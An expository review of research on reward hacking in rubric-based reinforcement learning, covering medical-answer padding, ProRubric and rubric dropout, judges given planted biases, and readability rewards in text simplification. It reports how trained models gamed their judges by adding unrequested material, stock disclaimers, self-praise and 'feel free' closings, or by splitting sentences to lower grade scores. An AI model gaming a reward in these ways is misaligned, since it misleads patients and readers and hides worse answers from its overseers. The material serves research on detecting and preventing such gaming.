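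The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. If these ratings reflect what a patient needs, the run counts as reward hacking.

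The judges' instructions may have made the result more severe. The judges were told to rate conciseness and warned that an answer with many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. Without this warning, they might have penalized the extra length less.

The scale for factual correctness also counts errors per answer, not per claim. An answer with three times as many claims will score lower even if each claim is as reliable as before. This may explain much of the drop in scores. As answers to a given question met more of the rubric during training, they contained more incorrect claims (correlation +0.183), but the proportion of incorrect claims barely changed (−0.027). A patient still reads more false statements in the longer answer.

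Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall scores but did not eliminate it. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, the overall score in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### What the criteria ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the remaining cause in the rubrics by having a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into types. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how much of that weight the answers received before and after training.

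| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met before (%) | Met after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Absence of factual errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Absence of something specified | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

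The first five rows, which carry 90.2% of the weight, are presence-based criteria, meaning that an answer meets them by including something. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carry only 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might ramble or mislead. A policy trained on such a rubric can therefore gain a lot of reward by adding material, with little penalty for adding too much.

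Safety disclaimers, which a single stock sentence can often satisfy, improved most. Style and communication improved least among the presence-based types. This group includes requests for clear language without jargon, which are arguably about the absence of a fault. Counting the entire group as absence-based would still leave presence-based criteria with 78.9% of the weight.

The average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Across eight checkpoints, longer answers to the same question tended to meet more presence-based criteria (correlation +0.525), but length was uncorrelated with meeting absence-based criteria (−0.005). Comparing answers to the same question keeps differences in question difficulty from distorting the result. However, two quantities that both rise during training will correlate in this comparison even if neither affects the other.

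Mahmoud and colleagues present this part of their explanation as correlational. Testing it directly would require retraining the model with less weight on presence-based criteria and more on penalties for padding and errors. They trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. The answers became longer and contained more claims, but the wording of each sentence may not have become harder, since they didn't measure syllables or words per sentence.

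### Why a sum favors cheap criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes much of it to how the reward is calculated. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and evaluated it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model's score on criteria specific to each conversation (rubric coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness criteria include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

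One user in the benchmark wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the advice to seek emergency care should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the reader.

The expected reward is the usual weighted sum, with each criterion's mark replaced by p, the probability that the policy meets that criterion. If two criteria have equal weight, raising p by 0.1 on either one adds the same amount to the expected reward, however hard the improvement is. Suppose a rubric for the fever question has ten equally weighted criteria. One requires the right decision about emergency care, which the policy makes 40% of the time. Three others require reminders about fluids, rest and a thermometer, each of which the policy includes 20% of the time.

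Raising the share of correct emergency decisions from 40% to 50% may take medical reasoning that the model lacks, and it adds 0.01 to the expected reward. Including each reminder 90% of the time takes almost no skill and adds 0.21. Even if the longer answer never got the emergency decision right, it would lose only 0.04 and still score 0.17 higher overall.

GRPO can strengthen this tendency. If all the sampled answers get the emergency decision wrong, they score the same on that criterion, so the reminders, which only some of them include, determine which answers training makes more likely.

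This argument describes what the reward favors, but it doesn't prove that training will produce it. Researchers can still test the argument without any training, by making particular changes to an answer and checking whether the reward changes as predicted.

### Editing answers before training

The study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100 points:

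| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by less than a point, while adding the name of a checklist item raised it by more than seven. A model that makes both changes would therefore be rewarded for a worse answer. This scoring could plausibly also make text denser, because naming specific items, such as conditions or tests, earns credit even without an explanation.

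Rewording had a small effect compared with adding material. The paraphrases weren't deliberately plainer or more technical, so they don't test either kind of wording directly. Still, the results suggest that training in this system affects style mainly indirectly, because the policy adds content to meet more criteria.

### Whether length itself does the damage

The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times the untrained model's 3,000, so length could well explain its appropriateness score. To test this, the study repeated the training with half the maximum response length. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only slightly, from 26.0 to 27.1, and coverage fell slightly, from 32.1 to 30.4.

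The shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the original length. The experiment therefore shows that cutting very long answers to this length doesn't help, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. Trained models whose answers stayed below 5,000 characters scored between 41.7 and 53.6 for appropriateness. Most were trained with a strong penalty for departing from the original model, so they had also changed less in other ways.

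Other controls make the scoring a more likely cause than the data or the weights. Supervised training on example answers to rubric prompts, without a rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to duplicate and formatting criteria left appropriateness at 25.3. If the easy-criteria argument is right, this is not surprising, because easy criteria usually far outnumber critical ones and can still make up for a critical failure.

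The decline is more certain than its size, which depends on the evaluator. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the main results, recorded a loss of 28.1 points, while a judge from the same family as the one used in training recorded 8.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard agreement score), but it did worse on criteria about the complexity of responses.

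### Paying for groups of criteria

The study's remedy, ProRubric, combines the 20 to 30 criteria of a typical rubric into two to five groups. For a medical question, the groups might cover recognizing an emergency, considering possible causes and planning tests. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains.

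If the criteria in a group are independent of one another, the benefit of improving one of them is

gain in expected reward per unit of p = (group's share of the total weight) × (probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group)

If a group of three criteria carries 30% of the weight, an ordinary sum with equal weights makes each criterion worth 0.10 regardless of the others. Under grouping, if the policy meets each of the other two 20% of the time, the third is worth only 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.012. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the third is worth 0.243. Grouping therefore rewards adding the last missing part of a nearly complete response far more than adding an isolated reminder.

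Compared with ordinary rubric training, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. The ProRubric model's answer to the parent of the feverish baby was half as long and met both of the physicians' criteria. With both models limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated ProRubric's medical answers better in 83% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

ProRubric rewrites the criteria as well as grouping them, so the study also tested grouping alone. Keeping every criterion word for word and requiring answers to meet all the criteria in a group gave an appropriateness score of 34.9, which recovers about a third of the original loss. Strict grouping may not be essential either. When the judge read the whole checklist and returned a single rating, appropriateness reached 36.7, practically the same as with ProRubric. In all three methods, no criterion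 adds a fixed amount to the reward by itself. But a single rating doesn't limit how much phrasing can affect the score.

None of these methods brought the medical model back to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, because its reward adds up the groups and extra material can still earn credit in another group. Part of the remaining problem is what the rubric omits. Adding one criterion, which asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness to 34.2 under the ordinary sum and to 43.1 with ProRubric. Some improvement was expected, because that criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. The result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics omit important faults, alongside the explanation based on arithmetic.

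### Where judges prefer the longer answers

The same kind of training had different effects in other domains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models that couldn't see the rubric compare answers from before and after ordinary rubric training. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the answer from before training. The last column uses a broader measure of appropriateness, which covers whether an answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's situation, omits unhelpful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

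| Domain | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna (%) | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 | +16.0 |

In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and appropriateness rose. The rubric reward for writing also favored added material, by 18.9 points in the editing test, so the model had an incentive to write more there too. The study suggests that the model may have integrated the new material into its texts instead of just adding it, but doesn't settle whether it did. A story or essay may also benefit from development that an answer to a worried parent doesn't need.

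Both judges also preferred the trained model in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna's preference was slight. The trained model scored lower for appropriateness, mostly because it included unhelpful or repeated material. Its greater completeness may have outweighed the extra length in the judges' preferences.

The judges disagreed most on science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, yet at most 1% of those preferred answers passed its check for unnecessary material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. GPT-5.6-luna instead preferred the untrained model in 151 comparisons and the trained one in 15, with no clear winner in the other 134. No human readers took part, so we can't tell from these results which judge was closer to what a student or scientist would want. But the results do rule out treating every increase in length as reward hacking.

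### Which biases a policy finds

Ordinary training runs involve many possible biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one the policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting a known bias. Their system, CHERRL, uses one judge for the ordinary rubric score and another that only detects a chosen feature:

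training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers can then see when the bonus rises without a matching improvement in the rubric score. They planted preferences for particular words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four preferences, separately on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, for eight runs in total.

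The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. For example, it learned to add "feel free" closings to medical answers and to fill other answers with forms of the word "empower". It did not exploit the bias toward warm phrases in instruction-following or toward the three-part format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced these features in those settings, so it had little chance to learn that they earned a bonus.

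Even among the six, the time to discovery varied widely. To explain this, the researchers compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 training steps. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a lower ratio means it was less common in the successful answers.

| Task and planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
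|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy found features sooner when they didn't conflict with doing the task well. When good answers often contain a feature, training reinforces it along with the useful content, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since both late discoveries were of self-praise.

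After discovery, a bias spread faster when the model could easily produce the feature, while the size of the bonus made little difference. When simply asked, Qwen3-4B included the particular words in every attempt, warm phrases in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but it used the three-part format in only 66%. The format also spread much more slowly during training. Training thus favored features that were easy to produce and already compatible with good answers, and the same tendency favors criteria that are easy to satisfy.

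Training with a planted bias produced lower scores on medical questions than training without one. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with the bias for particular words and 36.1 with the bias for self-praise. A policy that learns a shortcut may therefore still improve, but by less than it would have without the shortcut.

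Wang and colleagues didn't plant a preference for plain or technical wording, but their results suggest that a judge's preference for either could spread quickly, because a model can easily choose common words or add specialist terms, and good answers contain both. However, the 0.5 bonus is far larger than the reward change of about 0.01 from paraphrasing in the editing test. A natural bias that small might take much longer to influence the policy, or might never stand out from the other differences between answers.

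### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, the method ignores a random selection of the criteria but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers to the same question on the same criteria, so the comparison between them remains fair. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

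On average this doesn't change which answers score higher. If the method drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that factor. What changes is the amount of noise:

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of (weight × difference from the group average)²

Suppose one answer leads its group by meeting one criterion of weight 6, and another leads by meeting six criteria of weight 1. For simplicity, let each difference from the group average be 1. When f is one half, both answers have an expected lead of 3, but the variance is 9 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the signal in favor of the first is much less reliable. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might work, not as an established mechanism.

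One study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge using the same evaluation rubrics. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

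Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, and even with it the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropout therefore slowed the decline more than it improved the best model. A developer who can periodically check the model with a stronger judge could get much of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

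Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers after seeing the rubric, then measure how much less probable those answers would be if it hadn't seen the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In their four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

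When several criteria are similar, random dropping usually leaves at least one of them in place. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure, for example, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that groups criteria with similar text and drops each group as a whole about half the time. This version improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

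Dropout makes dependence on a single criterion risky, but it has the least effect on a policy whose lead comes from many small, easy points. ProRubric directly reduces the value of those points. Their reported gains of 2.0 and 10.8 points in medicine can't be compared, because the studies used different judges and measures. And since Yang and colleagues' stronger judge also scored against a rubric, its scores couldn't reflect faults that the rubric doesn't mention, such as padding.

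Their results by type of criterion are more informative about style. In medicine, dropping half the criteria raised the share that the stronger judge accepted from 31.3% to 44.0% for awareness of the user's context, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% for communication. Making shortcuts less reliable helped the policy keep more of the right content but barely improved how well it communicated that content.

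## When the reward asks for plain language

Style criteria carried little weight in the rubric training described so far. Other rubrics explicitly reward plain wording, and text simplification researchers have used readability scores as almost the entire reward. Models trained in these ways usually move toward whatever the reward measures, which may be shorter answers or sentences rather than language that readers find easier. How much content they keep depends largely on what else the reward measures.

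### Plain wording as a criterion

A rubric can leave plain wording to a judge's opinion or define it as a number. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, tried the second approach. They had language models translate general criteria, such as accuracy and communication quality, into Python programs that score an answer without a judge. The program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for HealthBench guesses who is asking from phrases in the question, then calculates the Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch–Kincaid grade of the answer:

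| Reader, guessed from the question | Full credit (4 points) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Reading Ease of at least 50, or grade of at most 8 | 2.5 points if Reading Ease is at least 30 or the grade at most 12, else 1 point |
| Health professional | Reading Ease of at most 50, or grade of at least 10 | 2.5 points |

The program awards up to 100 points, and the hardest possible answer to a layperson loses only 3 of them here. The lay standard is also looser than it looks, because the word "or" means an answer needs to meet only one of the two limits. In a text with 15 words per sentence, a Reading Ease of 50 corresponds to a grade of about 10, so an answer can earn full credit while sitting about two grades above the grade 8 limit.

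Treating readers differently is right, but the program identifies them crudely. It checks for lay phrases such as "simple terms" and "what is" before professional ones, so it classifies a question that begins "As a nurse, what is the safe dose" as a layperson's. "What are the health benefits of exercise?" matches neither list, so it falls under a third, more lenient standard for general readers. The program also sets no upper limit on difficulty for professionals, so an answer at a grade 30 reading level would get full credit. An answer at grade 6 would lose 1.5 points, even if the professional preferred it.

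A separate check awards 4 points for adapting to a patient or caregiver. An answer passes if its grade is 10 or lower or if it contains a phrase such as "this means" or "for example". A policy could earn these points by adding "for example" to an answer that is still very hard to understand. Dhole and colleagues used their programs only for evaluation, and they warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to trigger the checks without meeting their purpose.

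The program wasn't a good guide to quality even without that pressure. On 255 HealthBench questions, it scored the physician-written answer above a deliberately mismatched one in 42% of cases, compared with 52% for a language model judging the original criteria and 64% for GPT-5.5 choosing directly. Ties counted as failures, so 42% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Giving the program-writing models readability formulas and other text-analysis tools changed accuracy by +2, −5 and +4 percentage points for the three models tested, which suggests no reliable benefit. But the tools were provided as a set, so we can't tell from these results what the readability formulas contributed.

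Other medical rubrics leave the decision to a judge. *SpineBench* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores reports on spinal disorders by ten criteria, each worth 1 to 5 points. A report must explain the recommended surgery to the patient in non-technical language and separately justify it to the physician by citing guidelines, which avoids forcing one style on two audiences. However, the patient guidance criterion combines clear language with empathy and reassurance, so a warmer answer could score higher without being plainer.

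A good language score is also weak evidence that the rest of an answer is good. In *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models explain radiology reports to simulated patients. A judge scored language quality, which includes plain language, separately from safety and scope, which includes whether the model stayed within the report. InternVL3.5-38B scored 0.64 for language but 0.37 for safety and scope, and the smallest model in the same family scored 0.44 and 0.21. Training that rewarded only the language score would ignore safety and scope, where both models were weaker. The judge's preferences matched radiologists' in 79% of comparisons, though radiologists can check facts better than they can judge what a patient would understand.

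### A clarity criterion learned from preferences

Developers can also derive the criteria from examples of people's choices. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose criteria that explained why one answer in a pair was preferred. From 70 pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, they derived about 60 criteria and grouped them under five headings. The clarity heading includes an instruction to define uncommon terms and "avoid jargon unless the user context clearly warrants it".

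This heading contributed the most to predicting which answer people had chosen. Removing it lowered the judge's accuracy on held-out pairs by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for factual accuracy and 4.8 for comprehensive coverage. This suggests that the annotators preferred clear answers, but the heading also covers concision and the use of headings and bullet points, so the instruction about jargon may account for little of the 7.1-point drop.

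Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. The resulting rubric has no instruction to avoid jargon, and its mentions of terminology mainly require precision and consistency. This fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people rejected jargon more often than reward models did. The support is weak, though, because a language model wrote both rubrics and might have worded them differently on another attempt.

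### Shorter answers after training

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained on a reward that discourages jargon. They condensed thousands of physician-written HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11.5 on average, and the reward is the unweighted average of the scores on them. Under the tenth criterion, an answer should not be long, redundant or overly detailed, or use "advanced or unnecessary medical jargon". When this criterion is selected, it makes up roughly a ninth to a twelfth of the reward.

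The average length of the final answers differed considerably between the versions of the model:

| Training reward | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' criteria for each question | 425 |
| Health-SCORE criteria | 364 |

Training on the physicians' own criteria, which don't include the tenth criterion's general rule, produced a reduction about four fifths as large as the fall from 683 to 364, so that fall can't simply be credited to the tenth criterion. The Health-SCORE policy also had the selected criteria in its prompt during training, so it may have learned to write briefly partly by following an instruction. A run without the tenth criterion could have shown how much it contributed, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

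These results contrast with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, in which medical answers grew much longer even with a strong judge. The type of task may explain much of the difference. The Health-SCORE training questions concern health data, and many require the model to reorganize information the user supplied. In such tasks, added material is often an error. Several of the 29 criteria also penalize invention or unsafe advice, and the policy can avoid these penalties by leaving things out.

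In one example, a user asked for a write-up of a child's ear infection as a SOAP note, a standard format for clinical records. The original model added advice about painkillers and examination findings the user hadn't reported, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model kept to the information supplied, and the score rose from −0.25 to 0.82. The new note is shorter and more faithful, but it isn't plainer. It still uses the term "otitis media", and it abbreviates the section headings to S, O, A and P, which a clinician would recognize but many parents would not.

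The communication scores also show no sign that training made the language clearer. For Qwen3-32B, Health-SCORE improved accuracy, completeness and instruction-following, but communication quality stayed about the same whichever reward the researchers used. Putting the criteria in GPT-5's prompt, without any training, had a larger effect, raising its communication score from 0.54 to 0.65 and its accuracy score from 0.64 to 0.69. In that test at least, accuracy did not fall when the prompt asked for concise answers without jargon, although the prompt's many other criteria could have raised both scores.

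A criterion that combines length with jargon also gives the policy an unclear signal. A strict judge would fail both a short answer full of technical terms and a long one in everyday words, so the policy would get no reward for making only one of the two improvements. A lenient judge might pass the short technical answer because it meets half the criterion. The weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested often made this kind of error. A policy can probably learn to cut length more easily than jargon, since cutting length doesn't depend on what the reader knows.

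### Preferences after controlling for style

Xie and colleagues also used their rubric to train a model. Their judge chose the better of two answers to each of many real user requests, and they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They then measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A "style-controlled" version of this win rate adjusts statistically for features such as length and formatting.

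| Source of the training preferences | Win rate (%) | Style-controlled win rate (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | −8.5 |
| Judge with the learned rubric | 54.2 | 57.0 | +2.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | −4.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 50.8 | 46.4 | −4.4 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the rubric helped the model improve its answers without making them longer, whereas Skywork's score depended on verbosity. The first claim is plausible because the rubric-trained model's win rate was 14.2 points higher than the original model's after adjustment for style, up from 2.9 points before.

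The case against Skywork is weaker. The Skywork-trained model's score drops by 4.8 points when style is controlled, but the original model's drops by 8.5, so training with Skywork raised the controlled score by 7.5 points and the uncontrolled score by only 3.8. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, length does appear to explain part of the gain. The Skywork-trained model beat the original by 11.3 points without a length control and by 5.3 with one, while the rubric-trained model beat it by 9.3 and 6.0.

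Xie and colleagues took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper, so differences in the evaluation might account for part of the gap. More importantly for plain language, style control doesn't adjust for vocabulary, and these figures don't show whether the rubric-trained model used simpler or harder words than before. The preferences also depended on the whole rubric, so the results can't show that its clarity heading caused the gain.

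### Plainer wording that no criterion required

Wording can become simpler even when the rubric is about something else. *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how models answer people who care for relatives, many of whom have dementia. Its 29-question rubric covers five kinds of risk: ignoring signs of distress, stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. None of the five is about plain wording. GPT-5-nano checked each answer for these risks and recommended three improvements, and the model that wrote the answer then revised it. The procedure ran twice for each of six models on more than 20,000 caregiver posts. No model was trained.

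The researchers tracked the Coleman–Liau index, a readability formula that estimates a school grade from letters per word and sentence length:

| Measure | First answer | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman–Liau grade | 11.69 | 10.84 | 8.48 |
| Words per answer | 306 | 334 | 314 |
| Words per sentence | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| Average word length (letters) | 4.37 | 4.20 | 4.08 |

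The reading grade fell by 27% over the two revisions, although the answers ended slightly longer than they began. Sentence length hardly changed, so the models seem to have used shorter words. The SOAP note, by contrast, became shorter but not plainer. The size of the fall in grade is uncertain, because under the standard Coleman–Liau formula the reported change in word length would lower the grade by only about 1.7, roughly half the reported 3.2.

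The timing suggests that reducing risk was not the main cause of the simpler wording. On posts from a dementia forum, the first revision lowered risk scores by 51% to 97% across the six models, and the second changed them much less in absolute terms. But the first revision lowered the reading level by less than one grade, while the second lowered it by more than two. If safer content had required simpler words, the two measures should have improved together.

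Models may simplify their language whenever they revise an answer, or the evaluator's recommendations may have encouraged a gentler, more everyday tone. A comparison group that revised twice without the rubric would help separate these explanations, but Goel and colleagues don't report one. Clinicians who compared 50 first answers with their first revisions saw modest improvements in empathy, but they also found new errors, including advice to use a "sunshine list" that may not exist. The study therefore doesn't show that the simpler versions were more accurate.

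### Paying for readability directly

The experiments above mix plain wording with many other goals. Research on text simplification provides more direct evidence because the reward itself measures simplicity. Most of this work uses smaller models and predates current rubric training, but it shows what policies do when a readability formula determines the reward.

A model can easily improve its score on a readability formula without writing more clearly. The following sentence has 30 words, 38 syllables and a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 11.1: "People who walk for thirty minutes on most days of the week tend to have lower blood pressure and a smaller risk of heart disease than people who do not." Adding full stops after "week" and "pressure" splits it into three fragments that are harder to follow, but lowers the grade to 3.3. Rewarding a low grade encourages a policy to split sentences this way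 or to delete the difficult parts.

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) saw the second outcome in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public. After the model had learned from 3,030 abstracts paired with the less technical summaries that authors write for the same journal, they tried reinforcement learning with one readability formula, the Automated Readability Index (ARI), as the only reward. ARI estimates a school grade from characters per word and words per sentence. In pilot runs, the model often compressed an abstract into a very brief summary, sometimes just one sentence, which might be readable but can't contain most of the findings.

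They replaced the formula with two separate rewards. One pays for common words, measured by the natural logarithm of how often a word appears per billion words of English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3. The other deducts points for long sentences. In simplified form, the reward is

reward = 4 × (average word score) − s × (average words per sentence)

where s is the weight on sentence length. The weight determines which kind of simplification pays better. Raising the average word score by 0.1, which corresponds to words about 10% more common, is worth 0.4. When s is 0.05, the policy would have to cut eight words from its average sentence to earn as much. When s is 0.2, cutting two words is enough, and when s is 0.5, cutting a single word earns more.

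At 0.5, training collapsed within a few hundred steps, much as it had with ARI. Weights from 0.05 to 0.2 produced usable models:

| Training | ARI grade | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Words per sentence | Average word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired examples only | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| ARI as the reward, stopped early | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Two rewards, s = 0.05 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
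| Two rewards, s = 0.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same ARI grade, but the models reached it differently. With ARI as the reward, shorter sentences account for about 2.1 grades of the 2.9-grade improvement over training on examples alone, and the words became barely more common. With two rewards and a weight of 0.05, the sentences didn't get shorter, and all of the improvement came from vocabulary. A reader who struggles with technical terms would probably benefit more from the change in vocabulary, but the model that made it scores slightly worse on ARI than the model trained with ARI as the reward.

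Whether these rewrites reach high-school level also depends on the readability formula. The best model's rewrites score grade 12.5 on ARI, the end of high school, but 14.0 on Flesch–Kincaid, which is college level.

In many of Wang and colleagues' runs, the reading grade leveled off and then dropped sharply while the vocabulary became erratic. They took this as a sign that the policy was raising its reward by degrading meaning and language quality, so they reported the version saved just before the drop. A penalty for drifting from the earlier model delayed the drop. They note that without this penalty, a policy could earn a high reward by repeating a common word such as "is".

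Before the drop, the rewrites seem to have preserved the content reasonably well. The researchers used BERTScore to measure how similar in meaning each rewrite was to the human-written summary. The score was 0.64 after training on examples and between 0.62 and 0.64 after reinforcement learning. They also read 5% of the rewrites closely and report that their best model remained factually accurate. BERTScore alone could not establish that, since one wrong word can reverse a finding in an otherwise almost identical text.

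### Guarding the content

An earlier system had more protection built into its reward. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to simplify news paragraphs. Training compared several versions of each paragraph, much as GRPO does now. The reward multiplied scores for simplicity, fluency and salience (how much of the original information the new version keeps).

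Multiplication makes it hard to compensate for lost content with simpler language. Consider two invented versions of a paragraph:

| | Simplicity | Fluency | Salience | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple, much content lost | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Moderately simple, most content kept | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The first version has the higher average score, but the second scores higher when the scores are multiplied. An ordinary weighted rubric works like the average, so a few points for plain wording can make up for a missing fact.

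Laban and colleagues trained versions of the model with one part of the reward removed, which showed what each part prevents. The test paragraph was about NASA's Curiosity rover, which had spent 3,000 days on Mars and taken a new panorama. Without the fluency score, the model wrote fragments such as "The of.." and "The space agency has." because short phrases and extra punctuation improved its score on the readability formula. Without the salience score, its sentences were mostly fluent, but it left out the 3,000 days and wrote that "the team" had captured the panorama. Without the simplicity score, its output was harder to read than the original paragraph.

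The simplicity score also sets a target instead of rewarding ever simpler text. In news articles that professional editors had rewritten for younger readers, harder paragraphs needed a larger change in reading grade. The system therefore aims to lower a grade 10 paragraph by about 3 grades and a grade 15 paragraph by about 6. For vocabulary, it compares the average frequency of the words the policy inserts with that of the words it removes, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8:

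vocabulary score = 1 − |increase in average frequency − 0.4| / 0.4, with a minimum of 0

An increase of 0.4 earns the full score, while no increase and an increase of 0.8 both earn nothing. This removes the incentive to replace every word with the most common one available, but it can also penalize a sensible edit. "Vigorous" has a frequency of 3.54 and "strong" 5.23, so if a policy changed only that word, the increase would be 1.69 and the score zero. Because the reward is a product that includes this score, the whole paragraph would earn nothing.

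The reward also falls to zero if the new text is less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the original, or if it contains a named person, place or organization that the original doesn't. The length rule would have excluded one-sentence versions of scientific abstracts. The name rule catches many invented facts, but it also rejects helpful changes, such as replacing "La Paz" with "Bolivia". It probably wouldn't catch the error about the panorama, since "the team" isn't a name.

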